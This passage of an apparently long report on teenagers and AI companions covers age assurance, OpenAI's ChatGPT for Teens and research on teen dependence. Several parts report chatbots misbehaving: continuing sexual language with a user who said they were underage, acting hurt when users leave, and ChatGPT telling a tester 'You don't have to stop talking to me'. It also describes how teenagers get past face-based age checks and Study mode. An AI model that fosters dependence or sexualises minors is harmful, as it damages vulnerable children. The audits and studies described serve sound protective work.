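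3. Do the limits loosen with age? The parents of older children in Driscoll and colleagues' study asked for transcripts less often, but parents don't always step back on their own. Boele and colleagues found that Dutch parents tracked the location of older teenagers slightly *more* often than that of younger ones, perhaps because older teenagers go out more. If a product keeps the same settings from 13 to 17 unless a parent changes them, many 17-year-olds will probably have the privacy of a 13-year-old. The company could instead reduce access by default each year and ask a parent who wants to keep it to give a reason.

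4. Has someone defined emergencies beforehand? Without a definition, a frightened parent or a cautious company can call almost anything an emergency. One parent in Yu and colleagues' study wanted to hear about even "the most minor conversation", while most of the experts would have waited for a crisis. The family should know in advance what will trigger an alert, who will receive it and how much of the chat they will see. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that any extra access should serve a stated purpose and end after a set time, so that one bad week doesn't cost a teenager her privacy for the rest of the year.

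5. Does the design prompt a conversation? Parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study agreed that an alert should explain the context and suggest how to raise the subject, and should not simply present a raw transcript. The chatbot can help from the other side by asking whether the teenager has talked to an adult she trusts. Conversation also makes demands on parents. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) describes an app called CO-oPS, with which parents and teenagers oversee each other's mobile privacy and safety, and reports that parents were uncomfortable about giving up control. A simpler prompt may be enough. If the girl's mother learned only that her daughter had been chatting until ten past midnight, she could ask in the car on Saturday whether something had kept her awake, and the girl could decide how much to tell her.

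## Age assurance: how a product tells a teenager from an adult

A company can't treat a 15-year-old differently from her mother unless it knows which of them is using the product. The age assurance methods that require the least from users tend to be the easiest to fool, and stricter methods collect images of faces and passports from adults as well as teenagers.

### Six methods

Self-declaration means asking users their age. Facial age estimation uses software trained on photographs of people of known age to estimate a user's age from their face. Companies can also predict age from how and when somebody uses an account, or check an identity document. A phone can use a cryptographic proof to confirm that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. With a device signal, the phone's operating system sends an app the user's age range.

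| Method | Data it takes | Who holds the data | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | The company | A child enters an earlier year |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | Usually a contractor; nobody, if the phone analyses the image and deletes it | It misjudges people near the age limit, and someone older can sit for the picture |
| Prediction from behaviour | Times of use, topics, account history | The company, which has most of it already | Some adults behave like teenagers online, and some teenagers like adults |
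| Identity document | A photo of a passport or licence, often with a selfie | Usually a contractor, for days or longer | Some people have no document, and stored copies can leak |
| Cryptographic proof | A yes-or-no answer drawn from a signed credential | The issuer knows the person; the company gets the answer | Some people have no credential, and a child can borrow a phone |
| Device signal | The age someone enters when setting up the device | The operating system provider; the app gets an age range | The entry is wrong, or several people share the device |

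Facial estimation is the most widely adopted of the statistical methods, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026).

In the cryptographic method, an issuer such as a government checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. To show a product that the user is over 18, the phone computes a proof that the signed birth date is early enough. The product can check the proof against the issuer's public key but can't work out the birth date from the proof. A face scan can't replace the documents in the first step, because age estimates are too uncertain to serve as credentials, as the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) concludes in its report on tests funded by the Australian government.

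Companies often start with an unobtrusive method and ask for a face scan or a passport only if the user's age is still unclear. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT's users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system at launch, and its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives the rules as of late November. Together they describe five steps.

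1. The user states an age when signing up. Anyone who admits to being under 18 gets the teen version of ChatGPT.
2. A model looks for signs that an account belongs to a minor, whatever its owner said. At launch the signals included the age of the account, the usual times of day, patterns of use over time and the stated age. The November page adds the general topics that the user talks about.
3. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, the account moves to the teen version. OpenAI also chooses the safer version when it has too little information or isn't confident.
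4. An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. It deletes them within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an estimated age.
5. The prediction can change. An account that OpenAI has treated as an adult's for months may move to the teen version later, and its owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify. Once a user has verified, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

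The model can only identify people who behave like minors, and behaviour differs little around the age of 18. The 15-year-old who asked ChatGPT about chemistry in the afternoon also asked about a quarrel with her friend at half past eleven at night. Those hours and topics suggest a school pupil, but they could also fit an 18-year-old in the final year of school or a young chemistry teacher who has fallen out with a friend.

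OpenAI admits that the prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates on either page. The only public figure comes from a leak. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without the rate at which the system classed adults as minors, because even a good model might miss 12% of minors if OpenAI had set it to avoid misclassifying adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were put in the teen version, including some who saw verification as an invasion of privacy.

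The appeal corrects only the error of placing an adult in the teen version, because the adult will notice the restrictions and has a reason to complain. A teenager placed in the adult version may be happy there. Her parents can't correct the error themselves, because OpenAI lets only the account holder verify their age and advises parents to talk to their teenager about doing so.

### What the errors add up to

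Suppose a product has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

- Of the 100,000 minors, it catches 90,000 and misses 10,000.
- Of the 900,000 adults, it flags 45,000.
- It flags 135,000 accounts in all, and a third of them belong to adults.

Most people would guess that a system with error rates of 10% and 5% would be right more often than two times in three when it flags someone. The reason it isn't is that adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a small share of the adults is still a large number of people. In general,

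*share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + cm]*

where *m* is the share of accounts that belong to minors, *c* is the share of minors caught and *f* is the share of adults flagged. If only 3% of accounts belonged to minors, the same classifier would flag 27,000 minors and 48,500 adults, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A company can't predict how many adults it will inconvenience from laboratory accuracy alone. It also has to know how many of its users are children, which is what it was trying to find out.

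Classifiers of this kind usually give each account a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. Lowering that threshold catches more minors but also wrongly flags more adults. The figures below, also invented, continue the example with 1,000,000 accounts.

| Score needed to flag an account | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
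|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 30% | 1,000 | 270,000 | 73% |

Each step down the table flags more adults for every additional minor it catches. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 15,000 more minors but also flags 36,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each minor. The ratio rises to about 13 adults for each minor between 0.5 and 0.3, and to nearly 70 between 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining minors have the scores most like those of adults, so the classifier can catch them only by also flagging many adults with similar scores.

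The right setting depends on the product. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 makes sense if missing a minor does more than 13 times as much harm as wrongly flagging an adult. That seems likely if the minor would otherwise get sexual role-play and the adult can appeal in a minute. It seems much less likely if the adult loses access to information about self-harm that she needs for her work and would have to submit her passport to regain it.

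When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it gives them the safer version, which means it sets a low threshold for treating someone as a teenager. This is defensible, but the company should publish how often it classifies teenagers as adults and how often it classifies adults as teenagers. Without both error rates, outsiders can't judge how much the policy protects teenagers or how many adults it wrongly restricts.

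### Face checks near the age of 18

An adult wrongly flagged as a minor must then pass the second check. If that check estimates age from a selfie, its accuracy matters most for people near 18, because a 40-year-old rarely looks like a minor.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), from the US standards institute NIST, tested age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million official photographs. Its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The evaluation applies the rule that some shops use for alcohol, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age, rather than testing whether software can separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. The margin between 18 and 25 allows for mistakes.

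The table gives results for two of the better algorithms, the newest from the British company Yoti and one from Regula, on photographs taken in immigration offices. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

| Algorithm and estimated age needed to pass | 14-year-olds passed | 17-year-olds passed | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula, 25 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
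| Regula, 28 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Yoti, 25 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Yoti, 28 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |

With a buffer this large, good software stops nearly all 14-year-olds and most 17-year-olds. But the choice of supplier matters a great deal, because at a pass mark of 25 the best algorithm passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52%. NIST has since tested newer software. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the lowest rate at a pass mark of 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. The article doesn't give the age group, so we can't tell from this figure how much the best systems have improved.

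The Australian trial ran more than 27,000 face tests on volunteers, mostly school pupils. The Age Check Certification Scheme found an average error of about 2.4 years for 17-year-olds and 2.3 years for 18-year-olds. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years overall. When the minimum age was set at 16 with no buffer, the systems on average let through 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 38% of 13-year-olds, and turned away 14% of 16-year-olds. These averages exclude two suppliers whose results were consistently poor.

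According to the trial, an age gate needs a grey zone of two or three years on either side, in which users have their age checked by another method. To make it rare for minors to pass a gate set at 18, the system must require an estimated age of 21 or 22.

A low average error can therefore mislead a buyer. Paravision's *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* reports that Persona, which OpenAI uses, had an average error of 1.56 years across all tests and age groups in the Australian trial. Paravision's technology is part of Persona's system, so Paravision isn't a neutral judge. If the errors follow a bell curve and the software is as likely to guess too high as too low, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.95 years. Someone aged seventeen and a half would then pass a mark of 18 about 40% of the time. Raising the mark to 21 would cut that to about 4%, but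 it would also send 85% of people who had just turned 19 to another check. Neither OpenAI page gives the mark Persona applies to ChatGPT's users.

Young adults therefore bear most of the burden. For a product whose users are mostly in their twenties, the burden is greater than NIST's figures for adults suggest.

Error rates also differ by sex and origin. Hanaoka and colleagues found that Regula's algorithm passed 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or over, compared with 0.3% of boys born there. Yoti's passed 12% of girls and 2% of boys born in East Asia. Most algorithms made this mistake more often with girls, so face checks tend to protect girls less. The Australian trial's final report found no significant disparity between skin tones. But the Guardian reanalysed the trial's data and found less accurate estimates for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according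 to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

Estimating age is probably harder from bedroom selfies than from immigration photographs. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the average error of Yoti's algorithm rose from 3.3 years on immigration photographs to 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings.

### Getting past the check

All of these figures describe people who weren't trying to cheat. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, make-up or other deliberate attacks. A headline finding of the Australian trial is that suppliers are "actively mitigating" fake images and injection attacks, in which someone feeds the software a prepared picture in place of the camera's. This finding describes the suppliers' efforts but gives little information about how often attacks succeed. OpenAI mentions attempts to bypass its safeguards but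 gives no numbers.

There is some indirect evidence that repeated attempts would improve a teenager's chance of passing as an adult. One of the NIST researchers filmed himself for a minute, and the algorithms' estimates of his age varied from frame to frame even while he sat still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 17-year-old who can retake the picture needs only one high estimate. If she had a 6.7% chance of passing on each attempt, five independent attempts would give her a 29% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because attempts with the same face aren't independent, but companies still have a good reason to limit retries.

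A teenager can also ask somebody older to take the age check for them. A live selfie shows that a real person is in front of the camera, but not that this person owns the account. When Persona also asks for an identity document, it compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. A boy then can't use his brother's licence on his own, but he can still pass if his brother agrees to appear in the selfie.

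This makes it look unwise for OpenAI to stop predicting a user's age after verification. A teenager's older brother could spend a minute taking the selfie and turn off age prediction on the account for good. The rule does protect honest adults' privacy, as OpenAI says. A compromise would be to keep the exemption for people who verify with a document and let selfie verification expire after a year or so.

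### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require operating systems to give apps a user's age, so that each app doesn't have to work it out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed amendments in August 2026, and the governor approved them on 10 September. The legislation tracker GovBuddy reproduces the final text in *AB 1856* (2026).

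1. Whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the age or birth date of its main user. The Act expects this to be an adult or the user's parent, but it does not require anyone to check.
2. The operating system turns the age into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must ask the operating system or the app store for the signal. The developer receives the bracket and may not ask for more than it needs.
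4. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The last step gives the Act much of its force, because a company that has received a signal for a 14-year-old can't claim under other laws protecting minors that it didn't know the user was a minor. The state can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. Providers and developers who make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable if the signal is wrong.

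The signal is a form of self-declaration, but it has two advantages over a box on a sign-up page. A parent often sets up a child's first phone and has no motive to lie, and one honest entry then covers every app on the device. The age brackets also help products that should loosen their limits as teenagers grow up, because a parent can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, while a face scan that is off by more than two years can't do so reliably.

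The method works less well for a teenager who buys her own phone or shares a tablet with an adult, since the signal describes only the device's main user. A developer with "clear and convincing" information that the user is a different age must use that instead of the signal. The Act's examples are ages that account holders have given the company. It doesn't specify whether a prediction from behaviour would count, so it is unclear what OpenAI should do if a phone identifies its user as an adult but the user's chats suggest a 15-year-old.

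The system doesn't cover websites opened in a browser, because the signal goes only to app stores and the developers of downloaded apps. A company that offers its companion only on the web will never receive it. A browser is itself an app, so its developer will receive the signal, but the Act bars developers from sharing it with third parties for purposes the Act doesn't require. A browser's developer could therefore know that a user is 14 and still be unable to tell the companion website she has opened.

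The gap is smaller for products with both an app and a website. If the 15-year-old has the ChatGPT app on her phone, OpenAI must apply what it learned there about her age when she logs in to its website, at least from the same device. If she has only ever used ChatGPT in a laptop's browser, OpenAI has to rely on its own methods to determine her age.

Legislators considered closing the gap. An April 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856* (2026), describes an amendment that would have covered online services as well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, reports that the legislature then dropped the parts about browsers and websites, which EFF had argued threatened people's speech, privacy and security online.

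Without the extension, a 13-year-old only has to enter a birth date to reach a companion website, but the extension could have revealed to every site she visited that she was a child, including sites run by people who want to identify children.

EFF still regards the Act as unconstitutional. It accepts that the Act does not require verification, but expects the threat of fines to push companies into demanding documents or face scans. The protection for good-faith efforts makes that less likely, since a provider that passes on what a parent entered gains little by checking it. But a cautious legal department may not want to rely on how a court would interpret good faith.

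### Checking everyone or protecting everyone

A company that looks for minors has to examine adults too. In the hypothetical example, it analyses a million people's behaviour to find 100,000 minors. OpenAI already holds its users' chats, so its prediction may need little new data, but it uses private conversations in a way that few people had in mind when they wrote them. Users who dislike this can send OpenAI an objection or, if that option is available, verify their age through Persona instead with a picture of their face or passport.

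OpenAI called document checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one when it announced its plans, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. How much privacy adults give up depends on what happens to the documents. The law firm Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites a data breach at the chat service Discord as an example of the danger of individual services running their own checks. According to Biometric Update, the Australian trial found some suppliers building tools that could let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age checks. Such tools would require suppliers to keep records they could otherwise delete. The trial's main volume, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, gives none of its 48 participants any clearance on privacy or security.

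EFF argues that nobody should have to prove their age to use the internet, because every method links a person's offline identity to what they do online. That criticism is fair for document checks but goes too far for a cryptographic proof that reveals only a yes or no, or a face estimate that never leaves the phone. Even with these methods, users still have to trust that the software does what its maker promises.

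The alternative to age assurance is to give every user the protections meant for minors. Nobody would have to show a face or a passport, no minor would be mistaken for an adult and left unprotected, and a lonely 19-year-old would be protected too. But adults would lose things they are entitled to, such as sexual or violent fiction. A company with mostly adult customers would also be tempted to weaken the protections until adults stopped complaining. And a single set of rules can't give a 17-year-old more freedom than a 13-year-old.

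The choice is easier if companies consider each protection separately. Among other things, OpenAI's teen version reduces dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual role-play. Few adults would miss the first two, so a company could limit them for everybody without checking anyone's age. Many adults would object to losing sexual role-play, so age assurance is worthwhile for that protection.

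A company could then ask for proof of age only from people who want the adult features. If a fifth of the 900,000 adults in the example did, the company would check 180,000 adults, four times as many as the 45,000 whom the classifier wrongly flagged. But each of them would have chosen to be checked to get a particular feature, the other 720,000 would not have to prove their age, and the company would not need to scan a million people's chats for signs of youth. The 10,000 minors whom the classifier missed would start with the protections in place and lose them only if they got past the check.

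## Teen modes: what a companion may say and do with a minor

A teen mode usually changes a chatbot in three ways once a company treats an account as a teenager's. Content rules block or soften material such as explicit sex and advice on extreme dieting. Relationship rules govern how the chatbot presents itself, including whether it may flirt, claim to have feelings or encourage a user to depend on it. Product defaults cover settings outside the text of a reply, such as memory, notifications and reminders to take a break.

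The content rules would barely affect the 15-year-old who wrote to ChatGPT about her quarrel, because she asked for nothing that a company would block. The relationship rules would determine whether ChatGPT could tell her that it will always be there for her. The defaults would determine whether she saw a reminder after half an hour and whether ChatGPT brought up her friend's name again the next week.

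### OpenAI's rules for users under 18

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.
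- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Set clear expectations.

The models should also take extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, drugs, body image and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Extra care with secrets should prevent replies like "Don't tell anyone", which appeared in one of Yu and colleagues' chats.

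OpenAI added to these rules when it launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a part of Common Sense Media that tests AI products, audited it in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The audit describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model. The table combines the audit's description with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

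| Kind of change | What ChatGPT for Teens does |
|---|---|
| Content rules | Adds safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content; the teenager can't turn them off |
| Relationship rules | Bars romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, claims of feelings or consciousness, and pretending to have a body |
| Product defaults | Shows break reminders and cues that ChatGPT is an AI; keeps memory on; offers a tutoring mode for homework |

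The rules about relationships are the newest part of teen modes. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team had gone through the cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Starting with these cues is better than starting with a list of forbidden topics, because a chatbot can encourage dependence even when discussing a harmless topic such as chemistry.

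Some of the defaults work against these rules. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can make ChatGPT's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. OpenAI presents these options as a way to make the product feel personal without making it seem like a human relationship. But a very warm chatbot may feel like a friend to a teenager even if it never claims to have feelings. A company could let teenagers choose the colours and the voice but not the level of warmth.

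Break reminders are easier to defend, though we know little about whether they work. OpenAI shows them during long sessions, but neither announcement gives the session length that triggers one or the share of teenagers who then stop. A reminder based on session length would also miss a boy who opens the app for five minutes thirty times a day. For the girl with the quarrel, the time of night matters more than the forty minutes she spent writing. A reminder at midnight on a school night might be more useful than one after an hour on a Saturday afternoon.

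OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention any limit on notifications that invite a teenager back to the app. A company that wanted teenagers to take breaks would have little reason to send such notifications.

### Other companies

Other companies' policies for minors range from a modified product to a ban. Google offers a version of Gemini with teen protections. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots. Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since November 2025, and Replika officially admits only adults.

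Common Sense Media and its institute have rated all five products. The ratings of Character.AI and Replika come from Robb, in *AI Companions Presentation*.

| Product | Position of under-18s | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Teen mode | Unacceptable |
| Gemini | Teen protections | High |
| Meta AI | Safeguards under a court order to change | Unacceptable |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat | Unacceptable |
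| Replika | Officially excluded | Unacceptable |

These ratings don't show that Gemini is now safer than ChatGPT, because the tests took place at different times. ChatGPT was rated "High" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable" a year later, but between the two ratings the institute had merged its general test with a mental health support test that ChatGPT had already failed. The new rating could therefore reflect the change in the test as well as any change in ChatGPT.

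In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts and teen protections where the companies offered them. All four handled everyday mental health problems poorly, missing warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The companies have since released newer models, so the results are better evidence of a problem common across the industry at the time than of how any one product behaves today.

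### What teenagers say about dependence

Relationship rules make sense only if friend-like chatbots lead some teenagers to rely on them too much. The most detailed evidence comes from teenagers' own posts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum, written between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who gave their age as 13 to 17.

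Researchers compared teenagers' posts about AI companions with six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life (salience), changes their mood, takes up more and more time (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with other things they value, and draws them back after they try to quit (relapse). Teenagers described all six. Many had started using companions for support or creative play, and some later reported lost sleep, worse grades and strained friendships.

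We can't use the study to estimate how common this is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy" and so found teenagers who already thought they had a problem. They also accept that frequent use isn't harmful unless it causes distress or gets in the way of other things. A girl who spends two hours a day writing stories with a chatbot may be enjoying a hobby.

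The posts are more useful for showing how dependence develops and ends. Teenagers tended to cut down when they recognised the harm, when their offline lives picked up, or when changes to the platform frustrated them. The researchers drew four design principles from this, called CARE: comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit. Ease of exit is the most concrete, because a product can make it easy to leave a chat, delete a character or close an account.

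In September 2026 the same group published a larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to find those that teenagers had probably written, and ended up with 3,930 posts about chatbots including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. Again, the search favoured posts about attachment and distress.

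They attribute users' attachment to three features of a companion. It responds to what the user has just written, its memory gives the user and companion a shared history, and its persona makes it seem like a particular person.

*Responsiveness*, or constant availability, came up in about 40% of the posts. It makes a companion a convenient first place to take a problem. Some users had practised telling a crush how they felt, or tried out different pronouns before using them with other people. But some characters responded as if upset when a user said they would be away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

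A companion's memory can make a change to the product feel like a loss. Users who had a history with a character described grief when an update changed it, and one wanted the character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Minors who lost access because of age restrictions described losing something that had helped them cope.

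Chatbot personas didn't always stay within the roles that users had chosen. One user set up a character as a parent figure, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language. About a fifth of the posts were about chatbots steering conversations into romantic, sexual or gender-stereotyped roles. These posts are the strongest evidence here for relationship rules, because the users wanted limits and the products failed to keep them.

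The user who felt guilty about the crush knew that the chatbot wasn't real, and others felt obligation or grief while knowing that they were talking to software. This suggests that labels and reminders that ChatGPT is an AI won't prevent attachment by themselves. It probably matters more that the chatbot doesn't act hurt.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data with them, respecting their boundaries, and giving them technical and emotional support when they leave. A company turning off memory for teenagers could apply this by giving them a few weeks' notice and letting them save their old chats. Starting new accounts with little memory would be easier still, because those teenagers would have no shared history to lose.

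### Friend-like and plain styles compared

Reddit posts can't show whether a friendly style causes attachment or whether lonely teenagers become attached to any chatbot that replies. An experiment can test this by giving the same people a chatbot with and without the friendly style. *I am here for you* did this with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 (average age 13) and their parents.

Each participant read two transcripts, in random order, in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the friend-like version, the chatbot writes "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the plain version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings and that many students feel left out in such situations. Both chatbots encourage the pupil to speak to the group again. The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. The last column of the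 table gives the difference between the two chatbots' average ratings in standard deviations, calculated from the study's figures.

| Rating by adolescents | Friend-like | Plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.67 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

These are moderate effects for a difference of a few sentences. Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one and 19% thought them equally good. Parents leaned the same way but less strongly, with 53% preferring the friend-like version for their child and 29% the plain one. A company that switched to a plain style would therefore disappoint many teenagers and parents.

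The adolescents probably found the plain chatbot a little less helpful, although the researchers concluded that they found the two styles equally helpful. The difference wasn't statistically reliable in the researchers' adjusted model, but with ratings this spread out and a sample this size, a gap of 0.41 points would be reliable in a simple paired comparison.

Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plain one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where a standard deviation is 10) and were more anxious (51.3 against 44.9). Symptoms of depression didn't differ reliably between the groups. So the friend-like style, which creates the most closeness, appeals most to the adolescents with the most reason to become dependent, though they may also most need a kind reply.

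Nobody in the experiment chatted with a companion, so it measured first impressions, not dependence. The plain chatbot also referred to itself as "AI" in the third person and quoted research, and even the pupil's lines differed between transcripts, so we can't tell whether adolescents disliked the honesty about feelings or the stiff manner. A third version that was warm in tone but didn't claim to care would have been the most useful for designers.

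In *CompanionSim* (2026), which did not study teenagers, a sample of 628 Americans rated chatbots with companion-like behaviour slightly less likeable than others (a coefficient of −0.08) and trusted their competence less (−0.13). A chatbot that declares its affection too readily may put people off, so a company would not necessarily lose users by choosing a plainer style.

Longer trials of live chatbots have found little effect on average. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days did not significantly change people's social health or relationships. However, participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The second finding fits the theory behind OpenAI's rules, but it is only a correlation within the trial.

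UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes another trial, in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. If teenagers respond similarly, making a companion plainer would take away less comfort than its users fear. But the chatbot users in this trial were university students who had been assigned to it, and a chatbot may affect a 14-year-old who seeks one out at night more strongly, for better or worse.

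### How ChatGPT for Teens performs

OpenAI has begun to include tests of its under-18 standards in its system cards, the safety reports published with new models. The areas it names all concern content: self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. A good score would show that ChatGPT rarely gives a 14-year-old explicit material, but not whether the chatbot encourages her to rely on it. OpenAI should also publish results for its relationship rules, which distinguish its teen mode from a content filter.

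The Youth AI Safety Institute's audit did test them. Its staff had already run a set of prompts on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August 2026. They repeated the tests on accounts in the new mode between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts.

The content rules mostly worked. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally refused sexual and romantic role-play and did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. In 2025, according to Ortutay, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers had obtained detailed plans for drug use and extreme diets. The two studies used different prompts, so we can't measure the improvement. But ChatGPT missed the institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms tested, and its handling of crises got worse on some measures.

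The relationship rules were much less effective. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute's team, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that answers to prompts about friendship were no better after the launch. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

That sentence contains no romance and no claim to have feelings, so a filter for forbidden phrases would let it through. But the reply dismisses the friends' concern, when the rules call for the opposite. Fowler quotes only one sentence, and the rest of the reply may have been more sensible. A better answer would have asked what the friends were worried about.

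The audit also covered homework. Parents or teenagers can set hours when new chats start in Study mode, in which ChatGPT tutors a pupil instead of supplying answers. Testers could leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With Study mode off, a reminder to use it appeared in 91% of tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of assignments before the launch. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made Study mode easy to leave, after consulting teenagers and education experts. That is reasonable for a study aid, but a break reminder that is just as easy to dismiss will probably do little for a teenager who already finds it hard to stop.

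A teen mode protects only the teenagers whose accounts are switched to it. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protections in the meantime, so the test was too short to show that the system never works. But when a user plainly says she is 13, the system should switch her to the teen version at once and let any adult who was joking appeal.

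These results have limitations. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not explain every difference. The institute didn't check how closely its testers' scores agreed, and it didn't test voice chats or the settings for warmth. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, although the harsh verdict gives little sign that this softened the audit. OpenAI says that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Its specific objections, as Fried reports them, concern parental alerts, age prediction, crisis referrals and Study mode, and don't address the findings on friendship.

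Most of the tests also used separate prompts, whereas attachment develops over weeks. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT became less safe in long conversations. A tester would learn the most about the relationship rules by using one account for a month, with memory on, and gradually confiding more.

### Three hard cases

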